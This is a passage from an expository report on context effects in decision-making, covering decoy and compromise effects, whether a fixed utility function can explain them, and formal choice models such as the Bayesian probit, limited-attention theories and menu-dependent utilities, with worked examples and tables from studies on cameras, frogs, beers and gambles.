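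The difference between the top and bottom rows is strong evidence that the comparisons matter, and Rath and colleagues had predicted its direction. The full reversal in the bottom row, though, came from an exploratory analysis of a small group. Counting wins explains both results. The target and the competitor each have longer bars in total than the decoy, so whichever one a person can compare with the decoy gets an extra win. However, having to click on a winner each time may have encouraged people to count wins.

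If blocking a comparison only removes it from the sum, the results also bear on the formal models. In the race model's example, comparison with the decoy adds to both options' speeds, so an option falls behind when that comparison is blocked, as in the experiment. In the leaky competing accumulator, comparison with a distant decoy lowers the competitor's score. Without the comparison between target and decoy, the target in the earlier example would score −0.28 and the competitor −0.47, so the target should still win. If the reversal holds up in a larger experiment, it is evidence against the leaky competing accumulator.

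### Order, layout and units

The models' main inputs are the options' scores on each attribute. Rearranging the options on a page doesn't change those scores, so the models predict no effect of order. But in the large registered report, order clearly changed how often people chose the target. As Rath and colleagues note, Nathan Evans and colleagues reversed the attraction effect in 2021 by showing the options one at a time.

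Researchers can let attention depend on position, and some newer models do something like this. A model that Jennifer Trueblood and others proposed in 2022 produces repulsion when people attend mostly to dissimilar options. Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen suggest that the format determines whether people compare attributes or whole options. These explanations are plausible, but unless researchers measure attention separately, they can fit a model to almost any result by choosing the attention weights afterwards.

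Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, tried to measure the comparisons first. They point out that an option designed as a decoy may not work as one. If the target is 10 by 5, the competitor is 5 by 10 and the decoy is 10 by 4, anyone who judges by area will see that the target and the competitor beat the decoy by the same amount. The researchers therefore tested pairs of shapes and found star-like figures for which people saw that the target beat the decoy much more reliably than they saw that the competitor did. This difference was weaker for rectangles.

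Researchers first tested the shapes in pairs, then arranged three in a triangle, a layout in which earlier studies had found repulsion. The stars produced an attraction effect, and the rectangles produced no overall effect. Testing the pairs first lets researchers predict whether a decoy will help before they show anyone all three options, but it doesn't explain why some layouts make particular pairs easier to compare.

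## Could someone with a fixed utility function still show context effects?

Someone with a fixed utility for every option could still show context effects if she is unsure what those utilities are and uses the menu to help work them out. Her assessment of an option can then shift with the rest of the menu, as in the previous section's models, while the option's utility stays the same. Similarly, a doctor can revise a diagnosis after a blood test even though the patient's illness hasn't changed. She might therefore choose A from one menu and B from another without any change in her tastes.

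### Learning from what is for sale

Suppose a tourist wants a coat that fits. She doesn't know the local sizes, but she knows she is of about average build, so she picks the middle size in stock. She takes the 38 in a shop that stocks sizes 36, 38 and 40, and the 40 in a shop that stocks 38, 40 and 42. No single ranking of sizes can explain both choices, because both shops sell the 38 and the 40. She wants the same thing in each shop, but her belief about which size will fit has changed.

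Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, explains the preference for middle options as an inference from the products on offer. According to *Extending Compromise Effect Models*, the idea is that buyers are unsure how much they like particular features but surer how their tastes compare with other people's, and they take the range on offer as a sign of what other people want. Someone who thinks of herself as an ordinary calculator user may not know whether she needs 16 functions or 24, but she can guess that the middle model will suit people like her.

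Being unsure of one's tastes can make a compromise attractive, but it doesn't produce a context effect by itself. Suppose someone will turn out to care about only one of two attributes, with equal odds, and the options score (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3). If a score of $n$ is worth $\sqrt{n}$ to her, the middle option is worth 1.41 for certain and each extreme is worth 1.37 on average, so caution leads her to take the middle one. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) derives some statistical models of the compromise effect from rational choice under uncertain preferences. But in this example she would also choose the balanced option from a pair, so to explain why an option gains by *becoming* the middle one, her beliefs must also change with the menu.

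Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, shows that a shop's range can carry useful information for buyers, even though the shop wants to sell them things, when buyers and firms both respond sensibly to each other. Firms do exploit the inferences buyers draw from the range. For example, one may introduce a "premium loss leader", an expensive product of needlessly high quality, to make its other products sell better. The $429 bread machine that few people bought may have worked like this.

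Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much of the effect comes from inference. They had people judge where the available products fell on a scale from low price and quality to high, then calculated how large a context effect those judgements alone would produce. Inference accounted for two thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories, though these figures apply only to the products they used.

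Bertini and Wathieu report that, in three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, people would pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when the range was crowded with alternatives. They propose that people who are unsure how much quality matters give it more weight when the range is crowded, because they infer that other buyers care about small differences in quality.

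### Why a decoy can count as evidence

An explanation based on inferences about a market applies only where there is a market, but Andrew Howes and colleagues made a more general argument in 2016. They considered someone who wants the gamble with the highest average payoff but can't multiply chances by prizes exactly, so she has only a rough estimate of each gamble's value. She can also see, though not perfectly, which gambles have better chances and which have bigger prizes. They found that the choice rule with the highest average payoff uses both the estimates and these comparisons, and that someone who follows it shows context effects.

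A simplified case shows why. In it, she has no rough estimates and sees only the orderings. Chances of winning are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, prizes anywhere from $0 to $100, and the two are unrelated. The target has the better chance and the competitor has the bigger prize. On average, the larger of two such numbers lies two thirds of the way up its range, and the smaller lies one third of the way up. Each gamble is therefore worth $22.22 on average, so she has no reason to prefer either.

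A third option, the decoy, has a worse chance and a smaller prize than the target, but a better chance than the competitor. On average, the three chances lie at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the range.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% (best) | $50 (middle) | $37.50 |
| Competitor | 25% (worst) | $75 (best) | $18.75 |
| Decoy | 50% (middle) | $25 (worst) | $12.50 |

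The decoy is evidence about the target because she can compare the two. The target's chance of winning is now higher than two others instead of one, and its prize is no longer the smallest she has seen. The competitor's chance of winning is now lower than two others. If she ignored the decoy, she would have to pick between the other two at random, for an average of about $28. Using it gains her more than $9 per choice.

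The orderings matter less as her estimates improve. If she could calculate values exactly, the orderings would add no information and the decoy would have no influence. A decoy should therefore have the most effect when values are hard to work out and the target and competitor are worth about the same.

The argument also depends on where the decoy came from. In the example, all three gambles are independent draws from the same source. If an experimenter instead makes the decoy by copying the target and lowering its chance of winning, the decoy gives the chooser no new information about the target. A rule that works well across many natural choices could still mislead her in that experiment.

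### A fixed ranking for the frogs

Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, turns a similar idea into a model that researchers can fit to data, called the *Bayesian probit*. Each option $i$ has a fixed utility $\mu_i$, but the chooser sees only a noisy signal of it, $X_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$. The noise is normal with variance $1/t$, so a higher $t$ means better information. The noise in two signals has a correlation $\sigma_{ij}$, which is higher when the options are alike. Before seeing any signals, she treats the utilities as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. She then picks the option with the highest expected utility given all the signals:

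$$E[\mu \mid X] = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{t}\Sigma\right)^{-1} X,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations and $I$ is the identity matrix. With two options, this gives

$$p(i,\{i,j\}) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{t}{2}}\;\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{1-\sigma_{ij}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. This is a version of He and Natenzon's formula for pairs, with the correlation determining the distance between the options.

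Context effects appear when there are three options. If A and C are alike, a chooser's errors in judging them mostly cancel out when she compares them, so she can tell which is better. She is less sure how either compares with B. Suppose all she learns is that A beats C. Of the six possible rankings, three remain: ABC, ACB and BAC. A comes first in two of them and B in only one, although A and B would have equal chances without C. B is at the same disadvantage if C beats A.

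In *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, Natenzon (2016) applies the model to the túngara frogs' choices, which Lea and Ryan had described as irrational. Calls A and C were similar. The table shows call A's share of choices in three conditions, including one in which the frogs could not choose call C.

| Calls | Observed | Bayesian probit | Best-fitting random utility model |
|---|---|---|---|
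| A and B | 37% | 37% | 48% |
| A, B and C | 55% | 57% | 48% |
| A and B, with C unavailable | 61% | 60% | 48% |

The fitted utilities are 1.96 for B, 0.45 for A and −0.57 for C. If the model is right, B is the best mate on every menu, and frogs that choose A when C is present are making an understandable mistake.

The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because the model has seven adjustable numbers and the full dataset contains only six independent shares. A better test is to fit the model without the condition in which C was unavailable, then predict that condition. The Bayesian probit predicted a 61% share for A, which matched the frogs' choices, while the random utility model predicted 42%. But this is one prediction about one species, and nobody has separately measured whether B is the better mate.

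### Some comparisons are harder than others

In the frog study, Natenzon estimated how similar the calls were from the choices themselves. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, instead calculate the difficulty of a comparison from the options' attributes. For products, the ease of comparing $x$ and $y$ rises with the ratio

$$\frac{|U(x)-U(y)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k(x_k-y_k)|}.$$

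The numerator is the overall difference in value between the two options, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute, so advantages and disadvantages don't cancel. The ratio is 1 when one option dominates the other, and close to 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly balance.

Three of their phone plans illustrate this. For someone who uses 10 gigabytes a month, the costs are:

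| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total for 10 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.00 | $3.45 | $45.50 |
| 2 | $10.95 | $4.45 | $55.45 |
| 3 | $32.00 | $1.60 | $48.00 |

Plan 1 saves $10 on data compared with plan 2 and costs 5 cents more in fees, so the ratio is 0.99 and almost anyone can see that plan 1 is better. Plan 3 also beats plan 2, by $7.45, but it saves $28.50 on data and costs $21.05 more in fees. The ratio is only 0.15, and many people would need a calculator to tell which plan is better.

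In this theory, people choose erratically between two options that are hard to compare, but do not systematically favour either. A bias appears on larger menus when two options, such as a target and its decoy, are easy to compare with each other but both hard to compare with a third.

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on choices between products whose values the experimenters had fixed. Errors and inconsistent answers to repeated questions were both more than four times as common in the pairs with the lowest ratios as in those with the highest. This is good evidence that noise depends on tradeoffs in the way the theory requires, although it comes from choices between two options, where context effects can't occur.

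A further experiment suggests that difficulty comparing options can easily be mistaken for a preference. When people name the sure amount of money that a lottery is worth to them, they tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. This pattern reversed when Shubatt and Yang had people name the chance of winning that would make a lottery as good as a sure amount. Economists often attribute the original pattern to a fixed attitude to risk, which wouldn't produce the reversal. The reversal would occur if people found the comparison hard and pulled their answers toward the middle of the available range.

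### When the menu has nothing to teach

Simonson and Tversky anticipated the argument that context affects choice by giving people information about the options. They found context effects even when everyone had studied the ovens or cameras beforehand, and when earlier coupon prices gave no information about a coupon's value. In their view, people draw inferences from the context whether or not it gives them a valid reason to.

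Familiar products are also a problem for the argument. Sharpe, Staelin and Huber (2008), in *Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity*, found that people chose larger soft drinks when the smallest size was removed from the menu or a larger one was added. Most people have bought enough soft drinks to know roughly how much they want. A defender could reply that cup sizes vary from shop to shop, so choosing a cup by its position in the range is a reasonable shortcut.

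These results are stronger evidence against the idea that people learn about the market than against the idea that they perceive values with noise. Someone who has looked through pictures of five ovens hasn't necessarily compared every pair. Adding the larger Panasonic to the menu prompts her to compare it with the medium one, and that comparison may be what makes the medium one more appealing. A perfect reasoner would have made the comparison anyway, so the defender has to add that people mostly use the comparisons in front of them, which is plausible given the limits of memory.

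The coupons are harder to explain. The price of CDs in an earlier question, $5, shouldn't affect how much someone expects to enjoy a free CD. The best available explanation is habit. Past prices are usually informative in shops, and people may carry the rule of relying on them into an experiment where it doesn't apply. Wernerfelt makes this kind of argument for the compromise effect, giving everyday examples of such rules and showing that they could produce the effect in a laboratory. On this explanation, the person still has a fixed utility function, but her choice in the experiment is a mistake by her own standards.

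Some context effects occur without a market. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked people to choose between rescue plans after a natural disaster, using the same probabilities and amounts as an earlier experiment on gambles. The attraction effect was nearly identical to the one in that experiment. No shop had selected the plans to suit its customers, so Wernerfelt's explanation hardly applies here. The noise explanation still applies, since weighing the number of people a plan might save against its chance of success is at least as hard as valuing a bet.

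### What would separate noise from the absence of a utility?

Four of the five researchers who made the 2016 argument later tested one of its predictions in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2017). People chose among gambles displayed as grids of coloured squares, with five seconds to view them for each choice. The target and competitor differed in expected value by 0, 3, 6 or 9 points. For example, a 44% chance of 25 points is worth 11 on average and a 20% chance of 70 is worth 14, a difference of 3. Among the 42 people in the analysis, the decoy had a significant effect when the difference was 0 or 3, but not when it was 6 or 9.

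So decoys led people to choose somewhat worse gambles, but had little influence when the difference in value was large. The noise account predicts this, but so does a model in which the decoy adds a small bonus to the target's utility, because a large enough difference in value outweighs the bonus.

Gaudeul and Crosetto's finding that the attraction effect fades as people revise their choices is more helpful. If people make quick comparisons first and work out values later, the decoy should matter less with time. But Gaudeul and Crosetto explain the pattern with a race model that allows for revisions, so this evidence doesn't single out the noise account either. Their experiment also had a fixed right answer for people to discover, while the dispute is mainly about choices where nobody knows whether there is one.

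A sharper test would offer different groups the same target and competitor with different decoys, then give everyone plenty of time and experience with the goods. The groups' choices should converge if people have a fixed utility that they know only imperfectly, and remain different if the utility itself depends on the menu. Researchers could also change what a decoy is evidence of by first teaching people about a market in which products that beat a similar product usually turn out to be poor value. People who use the decoy as evidence should then start to avoid the target, while those who just like the contrast should not.

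Critics of the fixed-utility view disagree about what should replace it. Cao and Tsetsos (2022) describe context effects as a sign that an option's subjective utility changes with the alternatives. In *Learning What to Want*, Srivastava and Schrater go further and describe a learner that infers relative preferences from its past choices without ever calculating a utility. They also identify conditions under which an observer could describe the learner's preferences with an ordinary utility ranking. Consistent choices after long experience would therefore be evidence of stable preferences, but wouldn't prove that the chooser had calculated a utility.

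### Two meanings of utility

Hao and Lewis call these effects "choice reversals" instead of "preference reversals" because an experiment records what people choose, not what they prefer. It doesn't record their utilities either.

In the theorem at the start of this report, utility is a *summary of choices*. A reversal proves that no fixed utility summarises a person's choices, whatever her reasons. In this sense, the tourist has no utility function over coat sizes.

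Utility can also mean a *hidden quantity that guides choice*, such as how well a coat fits or how much someone would enjoy a camera. A reversal contradicts a fixed utility of this kind only if we assume that the chooser knows the quantity accurately and learns nothing about it from the menu. Defenders of fixed utility reject one or both of these assumptions.

If a theorist may assume any beliefs on each menu, a fixed utility function can fit every possible set of choices. The explanation is testable only if the same utilities, and the same rule for learning about them, must account for choices across many menus. Natenzon's model partly meets this standard. For choices between two options, it implies moderate stochastic transitivity, so a reliable cycle among three pairs would refute it.

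It is easy to believe that the tourist has a hidden size, because a shop assistant could measure her, and she would then take the same size from both shops. But for a frog choosing a mate, or a person struggling to choose between two cameras, most of the evidence for a hidden utility comes from the choices it is meant to explain.

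## Can the utility function be made to depend on the menu?

A utility function that depends on the menu can fit any pattern of choices, including those that no fixed utility function fits. Let $u(x,M)$, the utility of option $x$ on menu $M$, be 1 if the person chooses $x$ from that menu and 0 otherwise. The option she chooses from each menu then always has the highest utility on that menu.

Choice probabilities are just as easy to fit. Luce's rule with a menu-dependent utility is

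$$p(x,M) = \frac{e^{u(x,M)}}{\sum_{y \in M} e^{u(y,M)}}.$$

If the observed probability isn't zero, setting $u(x,M)$ to its logarithm makes the formula return that probability. In the camera experiment, camera B has a utility of ln 0.52, or −0.65, on the menu of two and ln 0.68, or −0.39, on the menu of three. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this "universal logit" to 1977 work by Daniel McFadden and others.

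Neither construction explains anything. If every menu has its own utilities, we can't predict someone's choice from one menu even if we know their choices from all the others. A menu-dependent utility can explain choices only when something limits how it can change from one menu to another.

### Effects of one option at a time

One way to limit it is to split the utility into parts. Zhang and colleagues use a formula that goes back to Batsell and Polking (1985):

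$$u(x,M) = v_x + \sum_{y} v_x(y) + \sum_{y,z} v_x(y,z) + \dots$$

The sums run over the other options on the menu. The first term is the option's own value. The term $v_x(y)$ is the change in the utility of $x$ when $y$ is also on offer, and $v_x(y,z)$ is any further change when $y$ and $z$ are both there. We can write every menu-dependent utility like this, because each term comes from subtracting utilities on smaller menus:

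$$v_x(y,z) = u(x,\{x,y,z\}) - u(x,\{x,y\}) - u(x,\{x,z\}) + u(x,\{x\}).$$

If we keep only each option's own value, we get the constant-ratio rule again. If we also keep the effects of single options, the model allows context effects, but not every pattern of them. The table shows how many numbers a researcher can choose freely in each version.

| Number of options | Own values only | Own values and single-option effects | All effects |
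|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 4,097 |
| $n$ | $n-1$ | $n(n-1)-1$ | $n2^{n-1}-2^n+1$ |

The last column is the number of shares that can vary independently, since a menu of $k$ options has $k-1$ of them. The middle column is smaller than the number of terms in the formula because only differences within a menu affect choices. Suppose we add 0.5 to camera C's own value and 0.5 to its effect on every other camera. Every option on a menu with C then gains 0.5, and no share changes. For the same reason, we can't tell from choices whether a decoy makes the target more attractive or the competitor less attractive.

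With three options, a model can fit any choice shares above zero using only the effect of each single option on another's utility. Zhang and colleagues describe the compromise effect as a joint effect of both extremes on the middle option, but an experiment with only three options can't establish that.

A real test needs four options. If only single-option effects exist, adding $z$ multiplies the odds of $x$ against $y$ by the same factor whatever else is on the menu. Adding camera C to a menu of A and B roughly doubled the odds of B against A, from 1.08 to 2.27, so adding C to a menu of A, B and a fourth camera should also roughly double them.

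The 1982 beer experiment lets us predict how people would choose with both decoys on the menu. Of the choices between the two main beers, the $1.80 beer got 43% with no decoy, 63% with its own decoy and 25% with its rival's decoy. Its odds were therefore 0.75, 1.70 and 0.33, so its own decoy multiplied them by 2.26 and its rival's by 0.44. With both decoys, the odds should be 0.75 × 2.26 × 0.44, which is 0.75 again because the two effects cancel out. If the beer's relative share were far from 43%, the theory would need a pair effect. The students saw only three beers at a time, so this prediction is untested.

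### The camera choices under four theories

Other theories restrict how the person chooses rather than the formula for utility. To compare them, suppose someone chooses camera A over camera B, and either one over camera C, but chooses B when all three are available. This is a simple attraction effect, with B as the target and C as the decoy.

| What the person does | Are the camera choices possible? | What she can't do |
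|---|---|---|
| Uses different rankings on different menus | Yes | Nothing, if she has enough rankings |
| Applies several criteria in a fixed order | No | Pass over an option that wins every pair |
| Picks the best option she notices | Yes | Treat two options as decoys for each other |
| Measures options from the lowest levels on the menu | Yes | React to a new option that leaves those levels unchanged |

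The most permissive theory lets a chooser use a different ranking on each menu. She might rank three cameras A, B, C when C isn't available and B, A, C when it is. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, prove that $n-1$ rankings are always enough to explain any pattern of choices among $n$ options this way.

To prove this, let $b$ be her choice from the full set, and for each other option write a ranking that puts that option first and $b$ second. If she chooses something other than $b$ from a menu, the ranking that puts that option first explains the choice. If she chooses $b$ from a smaller menu, at least one option is missing, and the missing option's ranking puts $b$ above everything that is left.

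The theory therefore has content only if we limit the number of rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest finding the smallest number that can explain the choices and taking the explanation less seriously as that number grows. Almost all possible patterns of choice over a large set need the full $n-1$ rankings, so finding that someone's choices need only two or three would be informative.

But the count is a crude measure, as they acknowledge. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs seven rankings if there are 100 possible slices. The voter who always picks the middle candidate needs more than 40 if there are 100 candidates, although her rule is just as easy to describe.

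### Criteria in a fixed order

*Sequentially rationalizable choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) also allows several criteria, but the person applies all of them in the same order on every menu and removes inferior options at each step. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter compares routes first by traffic and then by length. Route B has less traffic than route C, and she can't compare the traffic on any other pair. Route C is the shortest, then A, then B. When only two routes are open, she takes A over B and C over A because they are shorter, but B over C because it has less traffic. When all three are open, she eliminates C because B has less traffic, then takes A because it is shorter than B.

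So this theory can explain cycles but not the camera choices, however many criteria we add. She chooses camera A over B when only those two are offered, so the first criterion that separates them must favour A. The same is true of A and C. No criterion can therefore eliminate A from the menu of three, and the theory implies that she chooses it.

The theory can produce an attraction effect only if the decoy would beat the competitor in a direct choice, because the decoy could then eliminate the competitor before losing to the target. Túngara frogs showed the effect even though most chose the competitor, call B, over the decoy, call C. Most also chose B over the target, call A, but A was the most popular when all three calls were playing. These are group majorities, so they don't prove that any single frog broke the rule.

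Rubinstein and Salant discuss a version in which the chooser first removes dominated options. For example, a traveller might delete every hotel that costs more than another with more stars, and then use a complicated rule to choose among the rest. This procedure can't explain the effect of decoys, because it removes them before they can affect the choice. Rubinstein and Salant also give a simple test for the procedure. If adding an option makes someone switch from her earlier choice to a third option, she must never choose the earlier one when the added one is available. The camera choices fail this test, because adding C moved the buyer from A to B, yet she still chooses A when only A and C are on offer.

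The theory fits better with Tversky's gambles, where some people ignored small differences in the chance of winning. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) extends that idea to larger menus. In its model, a person goes through the attributes in order and ignores differences below some threshold. With finitely many options, this rule can produce exactly the same choices as applying criteria in a fixed order, provided no criterion is circular.

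Gray jays may do something similar. In a 2001 experiment that Manzini and Mariotti describe, all the birds preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm. None preferred the single raisin to the three. A bird that ignores a difference of one raisin but not a difference of two would choose this way.

### Options that go unnoticed

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) keeps a single ranking but drops the assumption that the person sees the whole menu. Someone searching online may pick the best item on the first page of results and never see one she would have liked more.

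A theory of limited attention would also be empty if it didn't restrict what the chooser notices, because we could explain any choice by saying that she notices only what she chooses. The theory therefore assumes that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. PrefGraph's *Limited Attention*, a guide to software for testing such theories, states this restriction formally.

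In the camera example, removing C from the menu of three changes her choice from B to A. If she hadn't noticed C, removing it would not have changed her choice. She must therefore have noticed C and still chosen B, so she ranks B above C.

The theory is consistent with the attraction effect, but we can't infer from her choices which camera she prefers. She may rank B first but overlook it when only A and B are on offer, in which case the decoy draws her attention to B. Or she may rank A first but overlook it when all three are on offer, in which case the decoy distracts her from A.

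The theory also allows every other pattern of choice from three options; a contradiction needs at least four. Suppose she chooses $a$ from $\{a,b,c\}$ but $c$ from $\{a,c\}$, which means she ranks $a$ above $b$. If she also chooses $b$ from $\{a,b,d\}$ but $d$ from $\{b,d\}$, she must rank $b$ above $a$. The theory therefore rules out this combination, in which $a$ and $b$ each act as a decoy for the other.

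This flexibility helps to explain why many other models of choice are special cases of this one, each with its own restriction on what people notice, as Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show in *Limited attention and models of choice*.

### Choosing relative to a reference

In a theory by Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella (2015), an option on the menu can act as a reference even if the person doesn't choose it. The person then chooses only among options that compare well with the reference. If camera C is the reference, B qualifies because it is better than C on both features, but A doesn't because it has fewer megapixels than C. Here too, the theory needs limits on what can serve as a reference. Otherwise we could make each chosen option its own reference and say that nothing else compared well with it.

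Tserenjigmid (2016), in *Essays in Behavioral Decision Theory*, removes the freedom to choose the reference point by calculating it from the menu. The reference point is the lowest level of each attribute among the available options, and each further increase above that level counts for less. The model produces both the attraction and compromise effects.

The decoy's effect here depends on its position. Suppose the competitor is (1,3), the target is (3,1), and being $n$ steps above the menu's lowest level on an attribute is worth $\sqrt{n}$. The two options tie at 1.41. Adding a decoy at (3,0) lowers the minimum of the second attribute, so the target leads 2.41 to 1.73. A decoy at (2,1) has no effect because it changes neither minimum, although the target dominates it too. Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model predicts a gain for the target in both cases.

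The 1982 experiment partly supports this, since decoys helped the target most when they widened the range on its weaker attribute. But adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the minimums either, so this theory can't explain the red bus example.

### Considering the options in order

The theories in the previous three sections predict one choice from each menu, whereas *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model* (Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid, 2014) predicts the probability of each choice. In this model, a person considers the most noticeable option first and takes it with the probability that Luce's rule gives it on that menu. If she passes it over, she considers the next most noticeable, and if she passes over all of them, she leaves with nothing.

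Suppose she notices the competitor first, then the target, then the decoy, and their values are 4, 2 and 1. Leaving with nothing has a value of zero. When only the competitor and target are available, she takes the competitor with probability 4/6. Otherwise she takes the target with probability 2/6, so its overall share is 2/6 × 2/6, or 11%. Adding the decoy lowers the competitor's probability to 4/7, so she reaches the target more often, and its share rises to 3/7 × 2/7, or 12%. The gain is small in this example, but it violates regularity.

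Echenique and colleagues apply the model to an experiment by John Doyle and others in a British grocery store. When shoppers chose between Heinz baked beans and a cheap local brand, 19% chose the local brand. After the researchers added a more expensive version of the local beans, 33% chose the cheap one. Heinz is the famous name, so shoppers plausibly considered it first.

The model predicts that, for any one person, an option considered before its rival can never gain share when another option joins the menu. Decoys can therefore help only one of the two options. In the beer experiment, both beers gained from their own decoys. This doesn't refute the model, because different students may have considered different beers first, but the same pattern in one person's repeated choices could refute it.

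The model can also produce the compromise and similarity effects. For the similarity effect, the music lover notices both Beethoven recordings together, before the Debussy. Adding the second Beethoven must also make the option of leaving with nothing more attractive. To allow this, the model gives that option a separate value on each menu, which restores some of the freedom that made the universal logit empty. Echenique and colleagues say that a modified version without these menu-specific values can still account for the effects.

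### Adding up ranks

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, propose a rule that uses only the options' ranks. On each attribute, the worst option on the menu gets one point, the next gets two, and so on. If the person pays attention $\gamma_k$ to attribute $k$ and there are $m$ attributes, then

$$p(x,M) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \gamma_k \,\frac{\text{points of } x \text{ on } k}{\text{total points on } k}.$$

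Any probability left over goes to choosing nothing. For the cameras, let attention be 0.9 for ratings and 0.6 for megapixels.

| Menu | A | B | C | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 35% | | 25% |
| A, B and C | 27.5% | 30% | 17.5% | 25% |

Adding C moves B ahead of A whenever attention to ratings is greater than attention to megapixels but less than twice as great. C has more megapixels than A but fewer than B, so B gains a point on both attributes while A gains one only on ratings.

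Basu Mallik and colleagues call this the attraction effect, but it is weaker than the effect in the camera experiment. B overtakes A, but its own share falls from 35% to 30%. Under this rule, adding a third option can never raise an existing option's share, because it doubles the total number of points from three to six and at most doubles the option's own points. The rule therefore can't reproduce the rise in B's share in the camera experiment. It also gives a decoy at least a sixth of all purchases, since the decoy gets at least one of the six points on every attribute, whereas only 2% of people chose camera C.

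This scoring can't produce the compromise effect if that means the middle option becomes the most popular. The middle option gets two points on each attribute, while one extreme gets three and one and the other gets one and three. The middle option's score is therefore exactly the average of the extremes' scores, so it can't beat both. It can gain a little relative to one extreme when the other joins the menu, but not relative to both. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that a version in which each higher rank adds less than the one before might produce both effects.

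### Describing the options differently

Another approach keeps the utility function fixed and changes what counts as an option. Camera B chosen from a menu of two and camera B chosen from a menu of three are treated as different options, so a person can rank them differently without inconsistency. This is formally the same as making utility depend on the menu, since the menu is now part of each option's description.

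It is also just as empty, because contraction consistency compares choices of the same option from different menus. If every option's description includes the menu, no option appears on two menus, so nobody can violate the condition.

Still, some new descriptions of the options help. Someone who always buys the second-cheapest wine breaks contraction consistency if we describe the bottles by price alone. From bottles at $10, $12 and $15 she takes the $12 one, but without the $10 bottle she takes the $15 one. As Kalai and colleagues point out, she may believe that the cheapest wine on a list is undrinkable. If we also describe each bottle by whether it is the cheapest on the list, a single ranking fits her choices.

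Rubinstein and Salant give a case in which the observer misdescribes the options from the start. A person receives two candidates' files in a pile and takes the top one without reading either. The observer concludes that she prefers that candidate, but she is ranking positions in the pile.

These descriptions have content because "cheapest on the list" and "top of the pile" can apply on many menus, so we can use them to predict choices from new ones. An observer could shuffle the files and see whether she still takes the top one. We also have to be able to tell which option a description fits before she chooses. "The option she ends up choosing" applies on every menu, but we can't identify that option in advance, so the description would fit any behaviour.

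The feature "beats another camera on both counts" passes both tests. A person who values it will switch from A to B when the shop adds C. She should also become more likely to choose A when the shop adds a camera that is worse than A on both counts but not worse than B on both.

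## Is it a mistake to let the menu change a choice?

A buyer who values a camera because it beats another one on the menu can be making a mistake, even if their choices are perfectly predictable. But the best-known early examples in this debate describe people who have good reasons for letting the menu change their choice.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an example of a menu changing a choice in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A man in a strange city walks into a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon for $2.50 or steak for $4. In a good restaurant he would have the steak, but he doesn't trust this kitchen, so he orders the salmon. The waiter then says that snails and frog's legs are also available. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak properly. Luce and Raiffa didn't treat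 him as irrational. They limited their consistency condition to cases in which a new option gives no information about the old ones.

Amartya Sen added cases in which the chooser learns nothing from the menu. A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her choices violate contraction consistency as clearly as the diner's do.

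Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Unlike statements, choices can't contradict each other on their own; they conflict only if we assume something about what the person is trying to do. Once we know that the guest wants fruit but doesn't want to take the last piece, her choices are consistent.

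Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, reaches a similar position from David Hume's view that reason finds the means to satisfy our desires but can't criticise the desires themselves, unless they rest on a false belief. On this view, we can't call someone's preferences irrational just because they don't fit a single order. We would have to trace the problem to their beliefs. Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons avoided this difficulty by assuming that every desire is a desire for more of one thing, pleasure, which puts all options in a single order. But Sugden points out that this is an assumption about human psychology, which could be false, and not a requirement of reason.

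### Do these examples excuse decoy effects?

The diner's excuse applies to some decoy effects. When people can learn something about the market or the target from a decoy, as in the models of learning from the menu, it is sensible for them to change their minds. The excuse is weaker for the pen experiment, because people learn little from an ugly pen about whether a Cross pen is worth more than $6.

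The guest's excuse requires an aim that depends on the menu, which some people who respond to context may have. Simonson found that people favoured the middle option more when they expected to justify their choice, and someone who has to defend a purchase to her boss has a reason to like an option that clearly beats another. But most people who choose a pen for themselves have nobody to convince. The guest would readily explain that she left the apple because it was the last one, whereas few people would say they took a pen because an uglier one was beside it, and many would probably be embarrassed to learn that this was the reason.

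### Paying for what was free

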